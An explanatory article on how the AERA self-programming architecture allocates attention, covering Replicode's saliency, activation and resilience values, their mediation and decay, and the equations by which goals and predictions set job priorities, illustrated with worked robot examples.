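# Attention and Goal Control in AERA, a Self-Programming Architecture

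## What AERA is and how it programs itself

AERA is a cognitive architecture, a general design for software agents that perceive, learn, plan and act. Eric Nivel and Kristinn R. Thórisson designed it at Reykjavik University in Iceland, together with research groups in Italy, Spain, Switzerland and Britain. An AERA agent starts from a seed, a small body of code, goals and rules that its designers write by hand. It then writes most of its own code, adding small executable rules as it gains experience and deleting the ones that predict badly. The designers ultimately want such agents to control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids for long periods without anyone reprogramming them.

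### Too little knowledge, time and computing power

The engineers of a conventional real-time controller know its inputs and tasks in advance, and can prove before they switch it on that every task will get processor time. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) presents AERA without such a proof. It follows the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. AERA has incomplete knowledge of both its environment and its task. The environment changes, is only partly observable at any one time, and may enter states that no designer foresaw. It must contain some regularities for AERA to learn, but these occur on different time scales and among events that look random.

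The scarce resources are processor time, memory and the time left before a deadline. According to *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), the project that produced AERA limited the system to eight computers with eight processor cores each and required it to respond within 0.5 to 5 seconds, roughly the pace of human conversation.

Under these conditions, a designer can ask only for a best effort, not optimal behaviour, and the architecture does not suit missions that need strict determinism or guaranteed response times. The system cannot process everything it perceives or could infer, so AERA uses attention to select the work that bears on its goals and leave the rest. Engineers also lack the knowledge to describe the environment and so cannot write all the rules for it, which means the system has to write them itself.

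### Self-programming

*Self-Programming* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2009) illustrates the idea with a Mars rover. If an alien waved its tentacles in front of the cameras, a rover of that time would have carried on as before. People on Earth would have noticed the creature, written new software and uploaded it. Nivel and Thórisson wanted a rover that could register the novelty, generate a new mission and produce the skills for it by itself, within the limits of its hardware and energy.

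Self-programming in AERA is defined by two properties. Operational closure means that the system's normal execution maintains its own working parts, adding some components and deleting others. Semantic closure means that the system controls this reorganisation for a purpose.

A system could have operational closure without semantic closure. Nivel and Thórisson took the idea of operational closure from the biologist Francisco Varela, who described living things as networks of processes that keep regenerating the network itself. An organism does this to survive. A computer has no such purpose because, as Nivel and Thórisson remark, death is no threat to it. A machine should instead count as failing when it doesn't fulfil its mission, and its designers have to supply at least the beginnings of that mission. Whether the goals in AERA's seed steer the rewriting of its code is therefore a question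 about semantic closure, which operational closure alone doesn't settle.

To control how it rewrites itself, a system must be able to read its own code and observe that code as it runs. AERA originally stood for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page on the project's website, "autocatalytic" refers to operational closure, "reflective" refers to semantic closure, and "endogenous" means that both processes run inside the system, where no outsider can modify them. The designers also prevent the system itself from modifying some of its parts, including the management of its motivations, which is why Nivel and colleagues call its autonomy *bounded*.

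The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-authored two of the 2013 reports on AERA, had proposed another way to keep self-rewriting on course. His Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Nivel and Thórisson rejected this approach in 2009 as impractical. Such a proof requires a complete formal description of the problem and of the machine, including its processor and operating system, which they judged far beyond the reach of engineers. They chose to "trade provable optimality for tractability" by having the system build partial models of itself and its surroundings, try them, and revise them according to the results. As a result, no particular change is proved to be an improvement. Whether AERA's changes to itself serve its goals depends on whether its machinery of evaluation and attention favours useful changes,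 and one can only find that out by examining the machinery.

### A fixed executive and a changeable memory

An AERA system divides into an executive, which stays fixed, and a memory, which changes all the time. The executive matches data against code, runs the code, schedules the work and checks how predictions and goals turned out. The memory holds observations, predictions and goals, and also the rules and programs that the executive runs, so most of what one would call the system's mind sits in the changeable part. (The documents on AERA's programming language draw the line a little differently, and count the software that manages the memory as part of the executive.)

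That language is Replicode, which Nivel and Thórisson created for the purpose. Ordinary programming languages suit human programmers but give little help to a program that has to work out what another program is for, because the compiled code no longer shows its structure. *Replicode*, the language's specification (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013), describes programs that are short, contain no explicit loops and all run in parallel. Each program reacts when data matching its pattern appears. Code is also data, so one program's pattern can match another program's code. The executive also leaves a record in memory whenever a model makes a prediction, and the system can learn from these records just as it learns from its sensors.

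Planning and learning both result from many small rules running in parallel, and the memory contains no separate module for either. Nivel and colleagues keep the rules small because replacing a small rule disturbs the rest of the system less than replacing a large one, and because a small rule is more likely to be useful in several tasks.

### Facts, composite states and models

AERA records each observation as a fact, which consists of the observed event, a likelihood between 0 and 1, and a time interval, in microseconds, during which the system takes the event to hold. A counter-fact records that something did not occur during an interval. A sensor reading enters the memory with a likelihood of 1 and an interval of a single instant. AERA treats no fact as permanently true, and its memory can hold conflicting facts at the same time, such as two readings that give different amounts of blue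 for the same object.

Goals and predictions have nearly the same form. A goal points to a fact that the system is to bring about within some time interval, and a prediction points to a fact that it expects within such an interval. At the deadline, the executive checks for a matching fact and records success or failure in memory as a new fact.

A composite state represents facts that matter in combination, as a set of fact patterns that must hold at the same time. The Replicode specification gives the example of a blue cube, in which some object X is a cube and the same X is blue. When observations fit both patterns at once, the executive creates an instance of the state with the actual object in place of X. The instance takes the lowest likelihood among its parts.

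Models do most of the work. A model links two patterns, a left-hand one for the cause and a right-hand one for the effect, and carries equations called guards that compute the values in one pattern from the values in the other. The executive can run it in two directions:

- In forward chaining, a fact or a prediction matches the left-hand pattern, and the model produces a prediction of the right-hand one.
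- In backward chaining, a goal matches the right-hand pattern, and the model produces a sub-goal: bring about the left-hand one.

An observed fact can also match the right-hand pattern, and the model then produces an assumption about what caused that fact. One model can do all of this at once for different inputs. The output of one model can be the input of the next, so predictions and sub-goals can pass through long chains of models. Their likelihood drops at each step to reflect that model's past errors. For example, three models in a row that are each right nine times in ten give a prediction with a likelihood of about 0.73.

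### Lifting a hand, forward and backward

The Replicode specification includes a small worked example with two models and one composite state. The names below come from the specification, but the numbers are added for illustration.

Model M0 encodes what happens when the system lifts a hand. Its left-hand pattern is the command "lift this hand by this distance", and its right-hand pattern is the hand at a new position one sampling period later. To compute the new position, M0 needs the old one, which appears in neither pattern. The old position comes from elsewhere. The composite state S says that some object is a hand and is at position *p*₀, and the model M1 says that whenever S holds, M0 will work if it starts from *p*₀. M1 is thus a model about another model. Nivel and Thórisson call such a model a requirement, because it decides whether M0 may run at all. M0's guards are simple arithmetic:

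- forward: new position = *p*₀ + distance
- backward: distance = new position − *p*₀

Suppose the right hand is at 20 cm. The executive recognises an instance of S, and M1 predicts that M0 will succeed with *p*₀ = 20. When the command "lift the right hand by 10 cm" appears, M0 has permission to run and predicts that the hand will be at 30 cm one sampling period later.

Now suppose the goal is for the right hand to be at 35 cm at a certain time. This goal matches the right-hand pattern of M0, but M0 cannot run until some requirement has predicted its success. The executive therefore first produces a sub-goal, an instance of S for the right hand with the position left blank, which is in effect a request for the hand's position. An observation puts the hand at 20 cm, M1 predicts success for M0, and the backward guards compute a distance of 15 cm and a starting time one sampling period before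 the deadline. The executive then produces a second sub-goal, the command to lift the right hand by 15 cm, which goes to the motor.

The motor may not carry out the command in full. AERA treats a command as a request, and a report of the command the device actually executed enters memory as an ordinary input. The executive compares each of M0's predictions with the outcome and updates M0's success count. A model that fails too often can no longer run, and the executive deletes most of those that do not recover. This cycle is operational closure at its smallest scale. Procedures that search recent inputs for the causes of unexpected events produce the replacement models, and each new model is new code.

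The goal about the hand will have come from another goal, by backward chaining through another model. The chain starts from a drive, which is a top-level goal such as "keep operating successfully". Nobody can directly observe whether a drive is fulfilled, so a hand-written top-level model specifies an observable event that counts as fulfilling it, such as a reward from the owner. The seed contains the drives, the top-level models and just enough other knowledge for the system to begin observing and acting.

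A system with only two models can run every inference that its inputs and goals trigger. A deployed system may hold thousands of models, so each observation can match many left-hand patterns and each goal many right-hand ones. Each match creates a job, which is a request to process one input with one program, and each finished job can produce new inputs that create more jobs. Pattern matching determines which inferences are possible. The executive chooses which of them to run first and which to drop based on the values it attaches to inputs, goals and models.

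### From a theatre in Paris to an open-source project

AERA grew out of an earlier system called Ikon Flux, whose development began in 1998. In 2005, a system built on Ikon Flux, called Loki, ran the stage machinery for live theatre, including a play that opened in Paris. Loki adjusted its reactions during rehearsals as the actors and the director adjusted theirs. It held about 300,000 objects in memory on average and ran for a total of 20 days. This showed that the approach could work in real time in a noisy setting. It is weak evidence for full self-programming, because Nivel and Thórisson report that they lacked the time and money for any formal evaluation, and they had prevented the system from rewriting a significant part of its starting code, including the drives.

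AERA came out of HUMANOBS, an EU-funded research project. The project ran from 31 December 2008 to June 2012, according to ISTC's *HUMANOBS*, the project page of one of the Italian partners. Its aim, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, was a virtual television host that would learn to conduct interviews by watching people do it and become about as skilled as an average human host. Three technical reports from Reykjavik University followed in 2013 and remain the main sources on how AERA works. One specifies Replicode. Another describes the architecture, first as a prototype and then in its final design, and calls the seed the Masterplan. The third, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2013), gives the formulas the system uses to rank its work.

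The AERA project's website now expands the name as Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. It describes the system as under development at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, and lists Cisco Systems as a funder since 2019. Some of the original team have turned to other designs. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022), from an organisation called General Systems Theory, presents a different approach to general intelligence. The newest papers in the AERA project's *Publications* list date from 2023.

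The website also calls AERA the only implemented system for achieving bounded recursive self-improvement. This claim is hard to reconcile with what the developers write elsewhere. On the page about AERA's language, *Replicode*, they attribute the work to "a very small development team" and describe Replicode as neither fully implemented nor fully explored. According to the README of the open-source AERA code, only one set of examples really works, because the syntax has changed since the others were written. The README also has a checklist of 37 functions, with ticks for those the developers have demonstrated or documented. Eleven have no ticks, including automatic focus based on the system's active predictions and goals.

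## Saliency, activation and resilience: the control values in Replicode

In Replicode, the executive keeps control values for every object. Saliency determines whether an object can serve as input to programs, and activation determines whether a program can run. A job can arise only when its input and its program are both eligible. A third value, resilience, is the time an object has left before the executive removes it. The order in which waiting jobs run depends on their priority, which AERA calculates separately.

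### What each value controls

Replicode stores an object's control values separately from its content. Every object belongs to one or more groups, which are workspaces with their own thresholds, and has a separate record, called a view, for each group. According to the specification by Nivel and Thórisson, a view holds the object's saliency and resilience in that group, when it entered and where it came from. A program's view also holds its activation. No program can alter an object's content once it exists, but programs can request changes to the values in its views, so an observation can gain or lose attention while its content stays the same.

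| Control value | Range | Which objects have it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 to 1 | All objects, including programs | Above the group's saliency threshold, the object can be an input |
| Activation | 0 to 1 | Programs and models | Above the group's activation threshold, the program receives inputs |
| Resilience | A length of time, possibly infinite | All objects | At zero, the object leaves the group |

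A value equal to its threshold counts as off. A saliency threshold of 0 therefore admits every object with a saliency above 0, and a threshold of 1 admits none. All objects above the threshold are equally eligible, so if the threshold is 0.5, an object at 0.51 is as eligible as one at 0.99.

Because code is also data in Replicode, a program has both a saliency and an activation. An active program with low saliency runs, but other programs can't take it as input. If its saliency is high and its activation is low, other programs can read its code, but it doesn't run.

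Resilience has no threshold and decreases over time. When it reaches zero, the executive deletes the view. It deletes the object itself only when the object has no views left and no other object refers to it. For example, a record of a ball's position refers to the ball. If the ball's last view expires before the record is deleted, the ball stays in memory until then, but it can no longer be an input.

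Programs also use resilience to replace themselves. Nivel and Thórisson give the example of a program that keeps track of where a ball was last seen. Replicode programs have no private memory, so when the ball moves, the program produces a new copy of itself that contains the new position and requests a resilience of zero for the old copy.

The specification is inconsistent about the unit of resilience. In the main text, resilience is a multiple of the group's update period, the interval at which the executive revises the group's control values. In the annexes, it is in microseconds, and the executive updates it at one fixed rate for the whole system.

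### One object in several groups

A program can normally react only to objects in its own group. This saves time, because each program has fewer objects to match against its patterns. It also lets designers rule out unwanted inferences that pattern matching would allow.

An object has a separate saliency in each group it belongs to and no overall saliency, so it can be salient in one group and not in another. The specification gives the example of a record of the system's own position, which belongs to two groups. The record has a saliency of 1 and a resilience of 10 periods in the first group, and a saliency of 0.5 and a resilience of 20 periods in the second. If both groups had a saliency threshold of 0.6, programs in the first group could use the record and programs in the second could not, even though it would stay in the second group for more periods.

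Groups are objects, and one group can belong to another. The inner group then has another control value, visibility, which the executive compares with a threshold in the outer group. If the visibility is above that threshold, programs in the outer group can react to the salient objects in the inner one. Visibility extends only one level, so if group A is visible in B and B is visible in C, programs in C cannot react to the contents of A. A designer can also set a group so that the executive copies its salient contents into any group where it becomes visible.

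Two groups may have different thresholds, which makes their saliencies hard to compare directly. The executive therefore converts each saliency according to its ratio to its group's threshold. For example, a saliency of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.2 and a saliency of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4 are both 1.5 times the threshold.

A group also has two values that apply to all its members at once, content saliency and content activation, each with its own threshold. If content saliency is below its threshold, no object in the group can be an input there, however high its individual saliency. If content activation is below its threshold, none of the group's programs can run there. These masks apply only within the group, so they don't affect members in any other groups they belong to. A system can therefore disable a whole body of code or data in a group with a single change.

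### Mediation: how requests become a new value

Any program in a group can request a change to an object's control values. It can request an increment, such as +0.3, or a new absolute value. Nivel and Thórisson call the process that turns these requests into a result mediation. For saliency it works as follows:

1. During an update period, the executive collects all requests that concern the object's saliency.
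2. At the end of the period, it averages them.
3. It adds the average to the old saliency.
4. It compares the result with the group's threshold. If the object has just become salient, the executive passes it to the active programs as a possible input.

Suppose an object has a saliency of 0.4 in a group whose threshold is 0.5. Two programs each request a change of +0.3 and a third requests −0.1. The average of these requests is 0.5 / 3, or about +0.17, which raises the saliency to about 0.57 and makes the object salient.

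The third step follows one passage of the specification. In another passage, the final value is the average of the requests, which would be 0.17 if this rule were applied literally to increments. The two accounts agree if the executive first converts every request into a target value. The three requests then become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, and their average is again 0.57.

Because the executive averages requests, the number of programs making the same request does not affect the result. Ten requests of +0.3 would raise the object from 0.4 to 0.7, just as one would. This is a sensible safeguard in a system with thousands of tiny programs. If the executive added the requests up, a hundred near-identical programs could push any object over the threshold by each requesting an increase of 0.01.

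Averaging also has some odd effects when there are few requests. If only one program in the example had requested +0.3, against the same −0.1, the average would have been +0.1, so the saliency would have reached exactly 0.5 and the object would have stayed off. A weak positive request can also leave an object with a lower saliency than it would have had without it. A request of +0.3 on its own raises the saliency to 0.7, but if a second program requests +0.05, the average drops to +0.175 and the saliency reaches only 0.575.

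A group's thresholds also go through mediation, so programs can make the group more or less selective, for instance when the system is overloaded. Programs request infinite resilience with the special value −1. The executive grants it only if the average of the requested values is −1, so a single request for a finite lifetime prevents it. Once an object's resilience is infinite, requests to increment it have no effect.

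Each group has its own update period, a multiple of a base period for the whole system. The executive checks for newly salient objects only at the end of the group's update period, so a group with a long period reacts slowly and can miss short-lived changes. If one program requests a change of +0.3 to an object's saliency early in the period and another requests −0.3 later, the two cancel out and the object never becomes salient.

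### Crossing the threshold, staying above it, and decay

Each view also has a setting that determines when a salient object is eligible as an input. There are two modes:

- In *synchronisation on front*, the object becomes eligible at the moment it crosses the threshold from below. It cannot be an input again until it has stopped being salient and crossed the threshold once more.
- In *synchronisation on state*, the object is eligible for as long as it stays above the threshold.

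A designer might choose the first mode for a doorbell ring, which calls for one reaction, and the second for an open door, which may matter to programs that become active later. In the first mode, a program that is inactive when the object crosses the threshold misses it. An object that is already salient when it first enters a group counts as having just crossed. The same applies to all salient members of a group when the group's content saliency rises above the threshold.

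In the first mode, if the doorbell rings again while the record of the first ring is still salient, and the new record is identical to the old one, nothing crosses the threshold and no program reacts. Replicode's automatic decay addresses this by lowering the saliency of a group's members over time, so that a new occurrence can cross the threshold again.

Nivel and Thórisson illustrate decay with a setting that is supposed to decrease saliencies "down to 80% of their value" within four update periods. In their arithmetic, however, saliencies fall *by* 80%, to a fifth of their starting value. In each period the executive subtracts 20% of the saliency the object had when it entered the group, so an object that starts at 1 goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and finally 0.2. An example in one of the annexes supports this reading, since a decay of 50 over four periods there means four steps of 12.5 each.

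With a threshold of 0.5, the object in this example stops being salient in the third period. If it occurs again after that with a saliency of 1, programs will process it again. If it occurs again during the decay, a saliency higher than the current one restarts the decay from the new value, and a lower one changes nothing.

Decay steps are requests, and the executive averages them with the requests from programs. A program can therefore keep an object in attention by requesting +0.2 in every period, which exactly cancels a decay step of −0.2. A designer can also apply the decay to the group's threshold. As the threshold falls, objects with lower salience become eligible, so the system can work through objects it had previously passed over.

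### Propagation to related objects

A change in an object's saliency can spread to other objects through markers, which are objects that record a property or a relation, such as "this cup has the colour blue". Nivel and Thórisson allude to Proust's cake, whose taste brought back a series of memories.

Saliency changes, unlike activation changes, can propagate between objects, and every object has a propagation threshold. If the cup's saliency changes by more than the cup's threshold, the executive requests a corresponding change for all the markers attached to the cup. If the change also exceeds a marker's own threshold, it goes on to the markers attached to that marker and to the other objects it refers to. A threshold of 1 blocks all propagation and a threshold of 0 lets every change through. The executive detects loops and stops a change from returning to an object it has already passed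 through.

When a change propagates to a group, the executive adjusts it according to that group's thresholds and then averages it with any other requests. Unlike most of Replicode's controls, propagation crosses group boundaries, because the change applies to every view of the receiving object. An object that becomes salient in one group can therefore make related objects salient in groups whose programs played no part in the original change.

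Changes in saliency spread along references between objects, whether or not the references are relevant to the task. If the goal is to grasp the cup, a rise in the cup's saliency can reach the marker for its position, which the system needs, and the marker for its colour, which it probably doesn't need.

### From likelihood to saliency, and from success rate to activation

The executive derives the control values of goals, predictions and models from the system's own reasoning. It sets a prediction's saliency to the prediction's likelihood, which the specification calls its confidence. It sets a goal's saliency to the estimated likelihood of reaching the goal. A goal also has a second likelihood, that the goal is valid, but the executive doesn't use it to set the saliency. A model's activation is its success rate, the number of its correct predictions divided by its total number of predictions.

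Both links limit how far the system pursues a line of reasoning. A model must have a good enough record to run, and each model in a chain multiplies the likelihood of its input by its success rate. For example, a chain might start with a likelihood of 1 in a group with a saliency threshold of 0.5. If every model has a success rate of 0.9, the sixth model's output has a saliency of 0.53 and the seventh's has 0.48, so no eighth model can use it as input. If every model has a success rate of 0.7, the chain ends after the second model, whose output has a saliency of 0.49.

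In their 2013 conference paper *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems*, Nivel and Thórisson describe how this affects the whole system. Predictions flow up from the sensors towards the drives, and goals flow down from the drives towards the motors. Only the best models produce predictions that reach the drives and goals that become commands. This saves the system effort on long chains of doubtful inferences, but it can also lose a plan that needs many steps, even when no shorter plan exists.

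Using the success rate as activation makes a model slow to react to change. A model that has been right 100 times out of 100 would have to fail 100 times in a row before its success rate fell to 0.5, and until then it would go on producing wrong predictions. The executive therefore marks a model as strong once both its success rate and its number of predictions have reached set limits. It then resets the success rate to 1 and reduces the number of predictions. If that number has only just reached its limit, the executive reduces it to 1. A single failure then lowers the success rate to 0.5, enough to switch the model off in a group with an activation threshold of 0.5. A model switched off this way moves to a second group, where the executive keeps scoring it without using its output.

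### Where relevance to goals has to come from

The specification describes salient data as data that contribute noticeably to the success or failure of something a group of programs is doing, in line with the focus on goals that Nivel and colleagues require of AERA. Mediation alone cannot guarantee that data with high saliency fit this description, because it averages only the values that programs request. The average has no term for goals, and it gives a request from a program that tracks an important goal the same weight as a request from one whose purpose has lapsed.

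Relevance must therefore come from the programs that make the requests. A designer could put a program in the seed that looks for active goals and requests a higher saliency for every object those goals refer to. If the designer leaves this program out or gets it wrong, mediation will run just as smoothly but direct attention elsewhere. Programs can also write other programs, whose requests count as much as those from the seed.

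Such an error would be hard for the system to trace. Groups can record when an object's saliency or activation changes, and programs can use these records as inputs. But the executive doesn't record the requests for these changes, because a request is not yet a change. The system can therefore detect that an object has become more salient, but these records don't show which programs caused the change.

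The link from likelihood to saliency doesn't fill the gap, because likelihood measures how probable something is, not how much it matters. Suppose one model predicts with a likelihood of 0.99 that the wall will stay white, and another predicts with a likelihood of 0.3 that a child will run into the road. With a saliency threshold of 0.5, only the prediction about the wall can be an input. Likewise, a vital goal that is unlikely to be achieved is less salient than a trivial one that is easy to achieve. The formulas for job priority also take urgency into account, but they only affect objects salient enough to be inputs.

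In a separate rule in the conference paper, Nivel and Thórisson count an input as interesting if it shares at least one variable with a goal the system is pursuing or a prediction it is monitoring, or if it signals that some state has changed. This test is quick but crude. A goal about the right hand's position would make every fact about that hand interesting, including its colour.

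## How goals and predictions set the priority of each job

The scheduler, part of AERA's executive, gives each waiting job a priority and always runs the highest-priority job next. For jobs that produce predictions and sub-goals, the priority is how much the input deserves processing at that moment multiplied by how useful the model currently is to the system. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel and colleagues define both quantities in seven equations, starting from the time left before a deadline and each model's record of correct predictions.

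An invented example will serve for all seven equations. An AERA robot waits tables in a café and has two goals to work on:

- It must be at table 4 within 20 seconds. Three models in a row led to this goal. A1 turned a drive into the goal of serving the guest, A2 turned that into the goal of having the tray on table 4, and A3 turned that into the goal of having the robot there.
- The side door must be shut within 80 seconds. A single model, B, derived this goal from another drive.

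Each of the four models has been right in 8 of its 9 predictions so far, and the designers have given both drives a likelihood of 1.

### Urgency

Equation 1 turns the time left before an input's deadline into a number between 0 and 1:

urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left + U)

The deadline is the end of the time interval attached to the input, and after it passes, the time left counts as zero. The longest time left is the maximum over all inputs in the system, including facts, predictions and goals. U is a positive constant that keeps the urgency of the input with the longest time left from being zero.

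Suppose the most distant input in the robot's memory is a prediction that the dishwasher will finish in 90 seconds, and U is 10 seconds. The denominator is then 100. The goal of reaching table 4 has an urgency of 1 − 20/100 = 0.8, the goal of shutting the door has 0.2, and the dishwasher prediction has 0.1. If nothing new arrives for 15 seconds, the urgency of reaching table 4 rises to 0.94, while the urgency of shutting the door rises only to 0.24.

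### Reliability, likelihood and expected value

Equation 2 defines a model's reliability:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

The robot's models each have a reliability of 8/10 = 0.8, compared with a success rate of 8/9 = 0.89. The extra 1 in the denominator lowers the reliability of models that have made few predictions. A model with one correct prediction out of one has a reliability of 0.5, while a model with 99 out of 99 has 0.99. The Replicode specification uses the plain success rate for a model's activation, so a single lucky prediction would give a new model an activation of 1.

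Equation 3 gives the likelihood of a prediction or goal as the product of the reliabilities of all the models in the chain that produced it. Inputs from the sensors have a likelihood of 1, and the programmer sets the likelihood of each drive. The goal of reaching table 4 therefore has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the goal of shutting the door has 0.8.

Equation 4 multiplies urgency by likelihood to get the expected value of any input other than a goal. For goals, Equation 5 uses a *combined* likelihood, which also accounts for predictions that the desired state will occur. If the robot already predicts with high likelihood that a waiter will shut the side door, it has little reason to work out how to shut the door itself, so the expected value of that goal should fall. This frees computing time for goals that still require the system to act.

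Assume that there are no such predictions in the café and that the combined likelihood then equals the plain one. The two goals have these expected values:

- reaching table 4: 0.8 × 0.512 = 0.41
- shutting the door: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The nearer deadline outweighs the longer and less certain chain of models.

### From expected value to priority

A job pairs an input with a program, so the scheduler also needs a number for the model. Equation 6 defines this number, the model's utility, as the highest expected value among the model's current outputs of one kind, either goals or predictions, divided by the highest such value for any model in the system. The most useful model therefore always has a utility of 1.

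In the café, A1 and A2 have also produced goals on the way to table 4. If all three goals in that chain are due in about 20 seconds, their expected values are 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, because each further model multiplies the likelihood by 0.8. Dividing these by the highest value, 0.64, gives A1 a utility of 1, A2 a utility of 0.8 and A3 a utility of 0.64. Model B's only goal is worth 0.16, so its utility is 0.25.

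The priorities of the two kinds of chaining job are then:

- forward chaining (Equation 6): the model's utility *for goals* × the expected value of the input
- backward chaining (Equation 7): the model's utility *for predictions* × the expected value of the goal

In forward chaining, one sensor reports the robot's position, which matches the left-hand pattern of A3, and another reports the state of the side door, which matches the left-hand pattern of B. A sensor reading holds for a single instant, so it has no time left, and Equation 1 gives it an urgency of 1. Its likelihood is also 1. The job that pairs the robot's position with A3 therefore has a priority of 0.64, and the one that pairs the door's state with B has a priority of 0.25.

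Two more models, C and D, illustrate backward chaining. C describes how robots move and could produce a sub-goal for reaching table 4. D describes how doors close and could produce a sub-goal for shutting the side door. Both have a reliability of 0.8. C has predicted that a second robot will reach the kitchen in 70 seconds, and this prediction has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. D has predicted that the kitchen door will swing shut in 10 seconds, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If no other model has a prediction with a higher expected value, D has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0.33.

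| Job | Utility of the model | Expected value of the input | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from the robot's position, with A3 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Predict from the state of the side door, with B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Find a sub-goal for shutting the side door, with D | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Find a sub-goal for reaching table 4, with C | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The goal of shutting the door has the lower expected value, but its backward chaining job comes first because D has the more valuable prediction.

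### Why goals rank predictions and predictions rank sub-goals

The design is crossed. A model's *goals* determine how soon it makes predictions, and its *predictions* determine how soon it produces sub-goals.

The first half follows from why models have sub-goals. A3 has one pending because something further up the chain depends on the state in A3's right-hand pattern. An input that matches A3's left-hand pattern may therefore show whether that state is about to occur. A model that has produced no goals may predict just as accurately, but no goal depends on what it predicts. Nivel and colleagues consider predictions interesting only if they bear on the system's goals.

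Conversely, a model with current predictions has recently matched something that the system observed or expects. Its causes are present, so a plan that uses the model can build on them. Nivel and colleagues describe the utility in this case as the system's focus on data that may fulfil its desires. They require planning and prediction to run at the same time, because planning needs fresh predictions and useful prediction needs up-to-date goals.

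Priority is less closely tied to particular goals and predictions in the second half of the design, because utility belongs to the model as a whole rather than to each match. D got its utility of 1 from a prediction about the kitchen door, which has no bearing on the side door. Models contain only variables, so one model of doors covers every door in the café, and a heavily used model gets a high priority for all the goals it could serve.

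The two halves also have different scales. Equation 6 divides by the most valuable goal and Equation 7 by the most valuable prediction, but both kinds of job are ranked in a single list. New sensor readings have an expected value of 1, whereas the likelihood of a sub-goal falls with every model between it and the drive. Forward chaining from new observations therefore tends to outrank planning, as it does in the café. Nivel and colleagues do not discuss how the two kinds of job should share the processor.

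### The scheduler at work

New jobs join a single list. Worker threads, which are parts of the program that run in parallel, carry out the jobs with the highest priority first. The executive recomputes priorities often, because deadlines approach, models gain or lose reliability, and goals come and go. An old job can overtake a newer one if its model has since become more useful.

A job cannot be interrupted once it has started. Yet in their other 2013 report, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture*, Nivel and colleagues require the system to suspend its current activity when something more urgent comes up, and to resume later if the activity is still worthwhile. The system can do this because an activity such as planning a route consists of many short jobs, and the scheduler can leave the remaining ones waiting while it deals with the emergency. The jobs also need to take roughly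 equal time, because none of the seven equations has a term for how long a job takes, so a slow job and a quick one with the same priority count as equally good uses of the processor.

A job can leave the list without running. According to Nivel and colleagues, this commonly happens when the executive has cancelled its input or deleted its program, or when its priority has dropped to zero. A single failed prediction can remove many jobs, because the executive cancels every prediction that depended on it, along with the jobs waiting to process them.

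Assessment jobs do not compete with other jobs. A timer triggers one at the deadline of each prediction or goal to record whether it succeeded or failed. These jobs have their own list and threads, so a backlog of reasoning does not delay them.

Assessment jobs, however, get their evidence from monitoring jobs, which do compete with other jobs. A monitoring job compares an input with a prediction or goal, and has the same priority as the chaining job that led to it. When the system is overloaded, the executive may cancel a monitoring job that would have confirmed a prediction. The assessment job then finds no evidence for or against the prediction and declares a failure.

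Nivel and colleagues partly allow for the possibility that the system missed a predicted event because it wasn't checking for it. When the event isn't observed, the executive records a counter-fact and sets the counter-fact's likelihood to the utility of the model that made the prediction. The absence therefore gets a low likelihood if the system was paying little attention to that model. But Nivel and colleagues describe no similar discount for the model's own score. A neglected model could therefore lose reliability because its predictions weren't checked, which would lower its future priorities further.

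### Attention as a result of scheduling

Nivel and colleagues define an interesting input as one that high-priority jobs process, so attention in AERA is the order in which the scheduler runs jobs, not a separate module. The same scheme covers predicting, planning and learning, although learning jobs have their own priority formula. AERA can also direct its attention outward by sending commands that point or configure its sensors.

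The system attends to more things when its threads get further down the list of jobs. If the café robot has time for only one of the four jobs in the table, it will just predict from its own position. With time for all four, it will also check on the door and plan for both goals. The formulas are the same in both cases and contain no measure of processor load. Low-priority jobs wait until the executive cancels them if time is short, but when there is enough time, the threads reach jobs of less immediate value, including speculative ones.

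Based on the design, Nivel and colleagues expect the system to alternate between having too little processor time and having time to spare. A shortage favours efficient models, which free up processor time. The system then uses that time for more speculative reasoning until it runs short again. The equations alone do not guarantee this cycle, because efficiency improves only if the jobs that still run during a shortage include those that produce better models.

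*Anytime Bounded Rationality* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2015) kept the 2013 design's idea of ranking computation by value. Its value-driven model is meant to cope with variations in both resources and knowledge. The model maintains several courses of action at once, over different time scales, and revises them so that they are ready to execute when needed.

### Filters that act before the ranking

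Two thresholds, one for the likelihood of inputs and one for the reliability of models, exclude some work before the scheduler computes any priorities. They correspond to the saliency and activation thresholds of Replicode.

Urgency does not affect these filters. With a likelihood threshold of 0.5, the goal of reaching table 4 just passes with a likelihood of 0.512, but a sub-goal derived through one more model would have a likelihood of 0.41 and fail, even if it were due within a second.

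Nivel and colleagues give two accounts of what happens to an unreliable model. In their description of scheduling, the model stays off until the threshold is "increased". They presumably mean lowered, since raising the threshold would make it harder for the model to pass. In their description of monitoring, which is closer to the Replicode specification, the model keeps making *silent* predictions that only the executive uses, until it either recovers or falls below a second, lower threshold for deletion.

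Replicode resets the success rate of strong models so that a long record does not delay these switches. Here the executive instead uses a temporary reliability, calculated as if the model had made a fixed, smaller number of predictions.

Models can change the filters, much as programs can change a group's thresholds in Replicode. The executive regularly measures how late the system is in reaching its goals and how long jobs wait in the scheduler, and puts the results in memory as inputs. The system could in principle learn to raise the likelihood threshold when it falls behind, which would remove doubtful work from consideration instead of leaving it at the bottom of the list.

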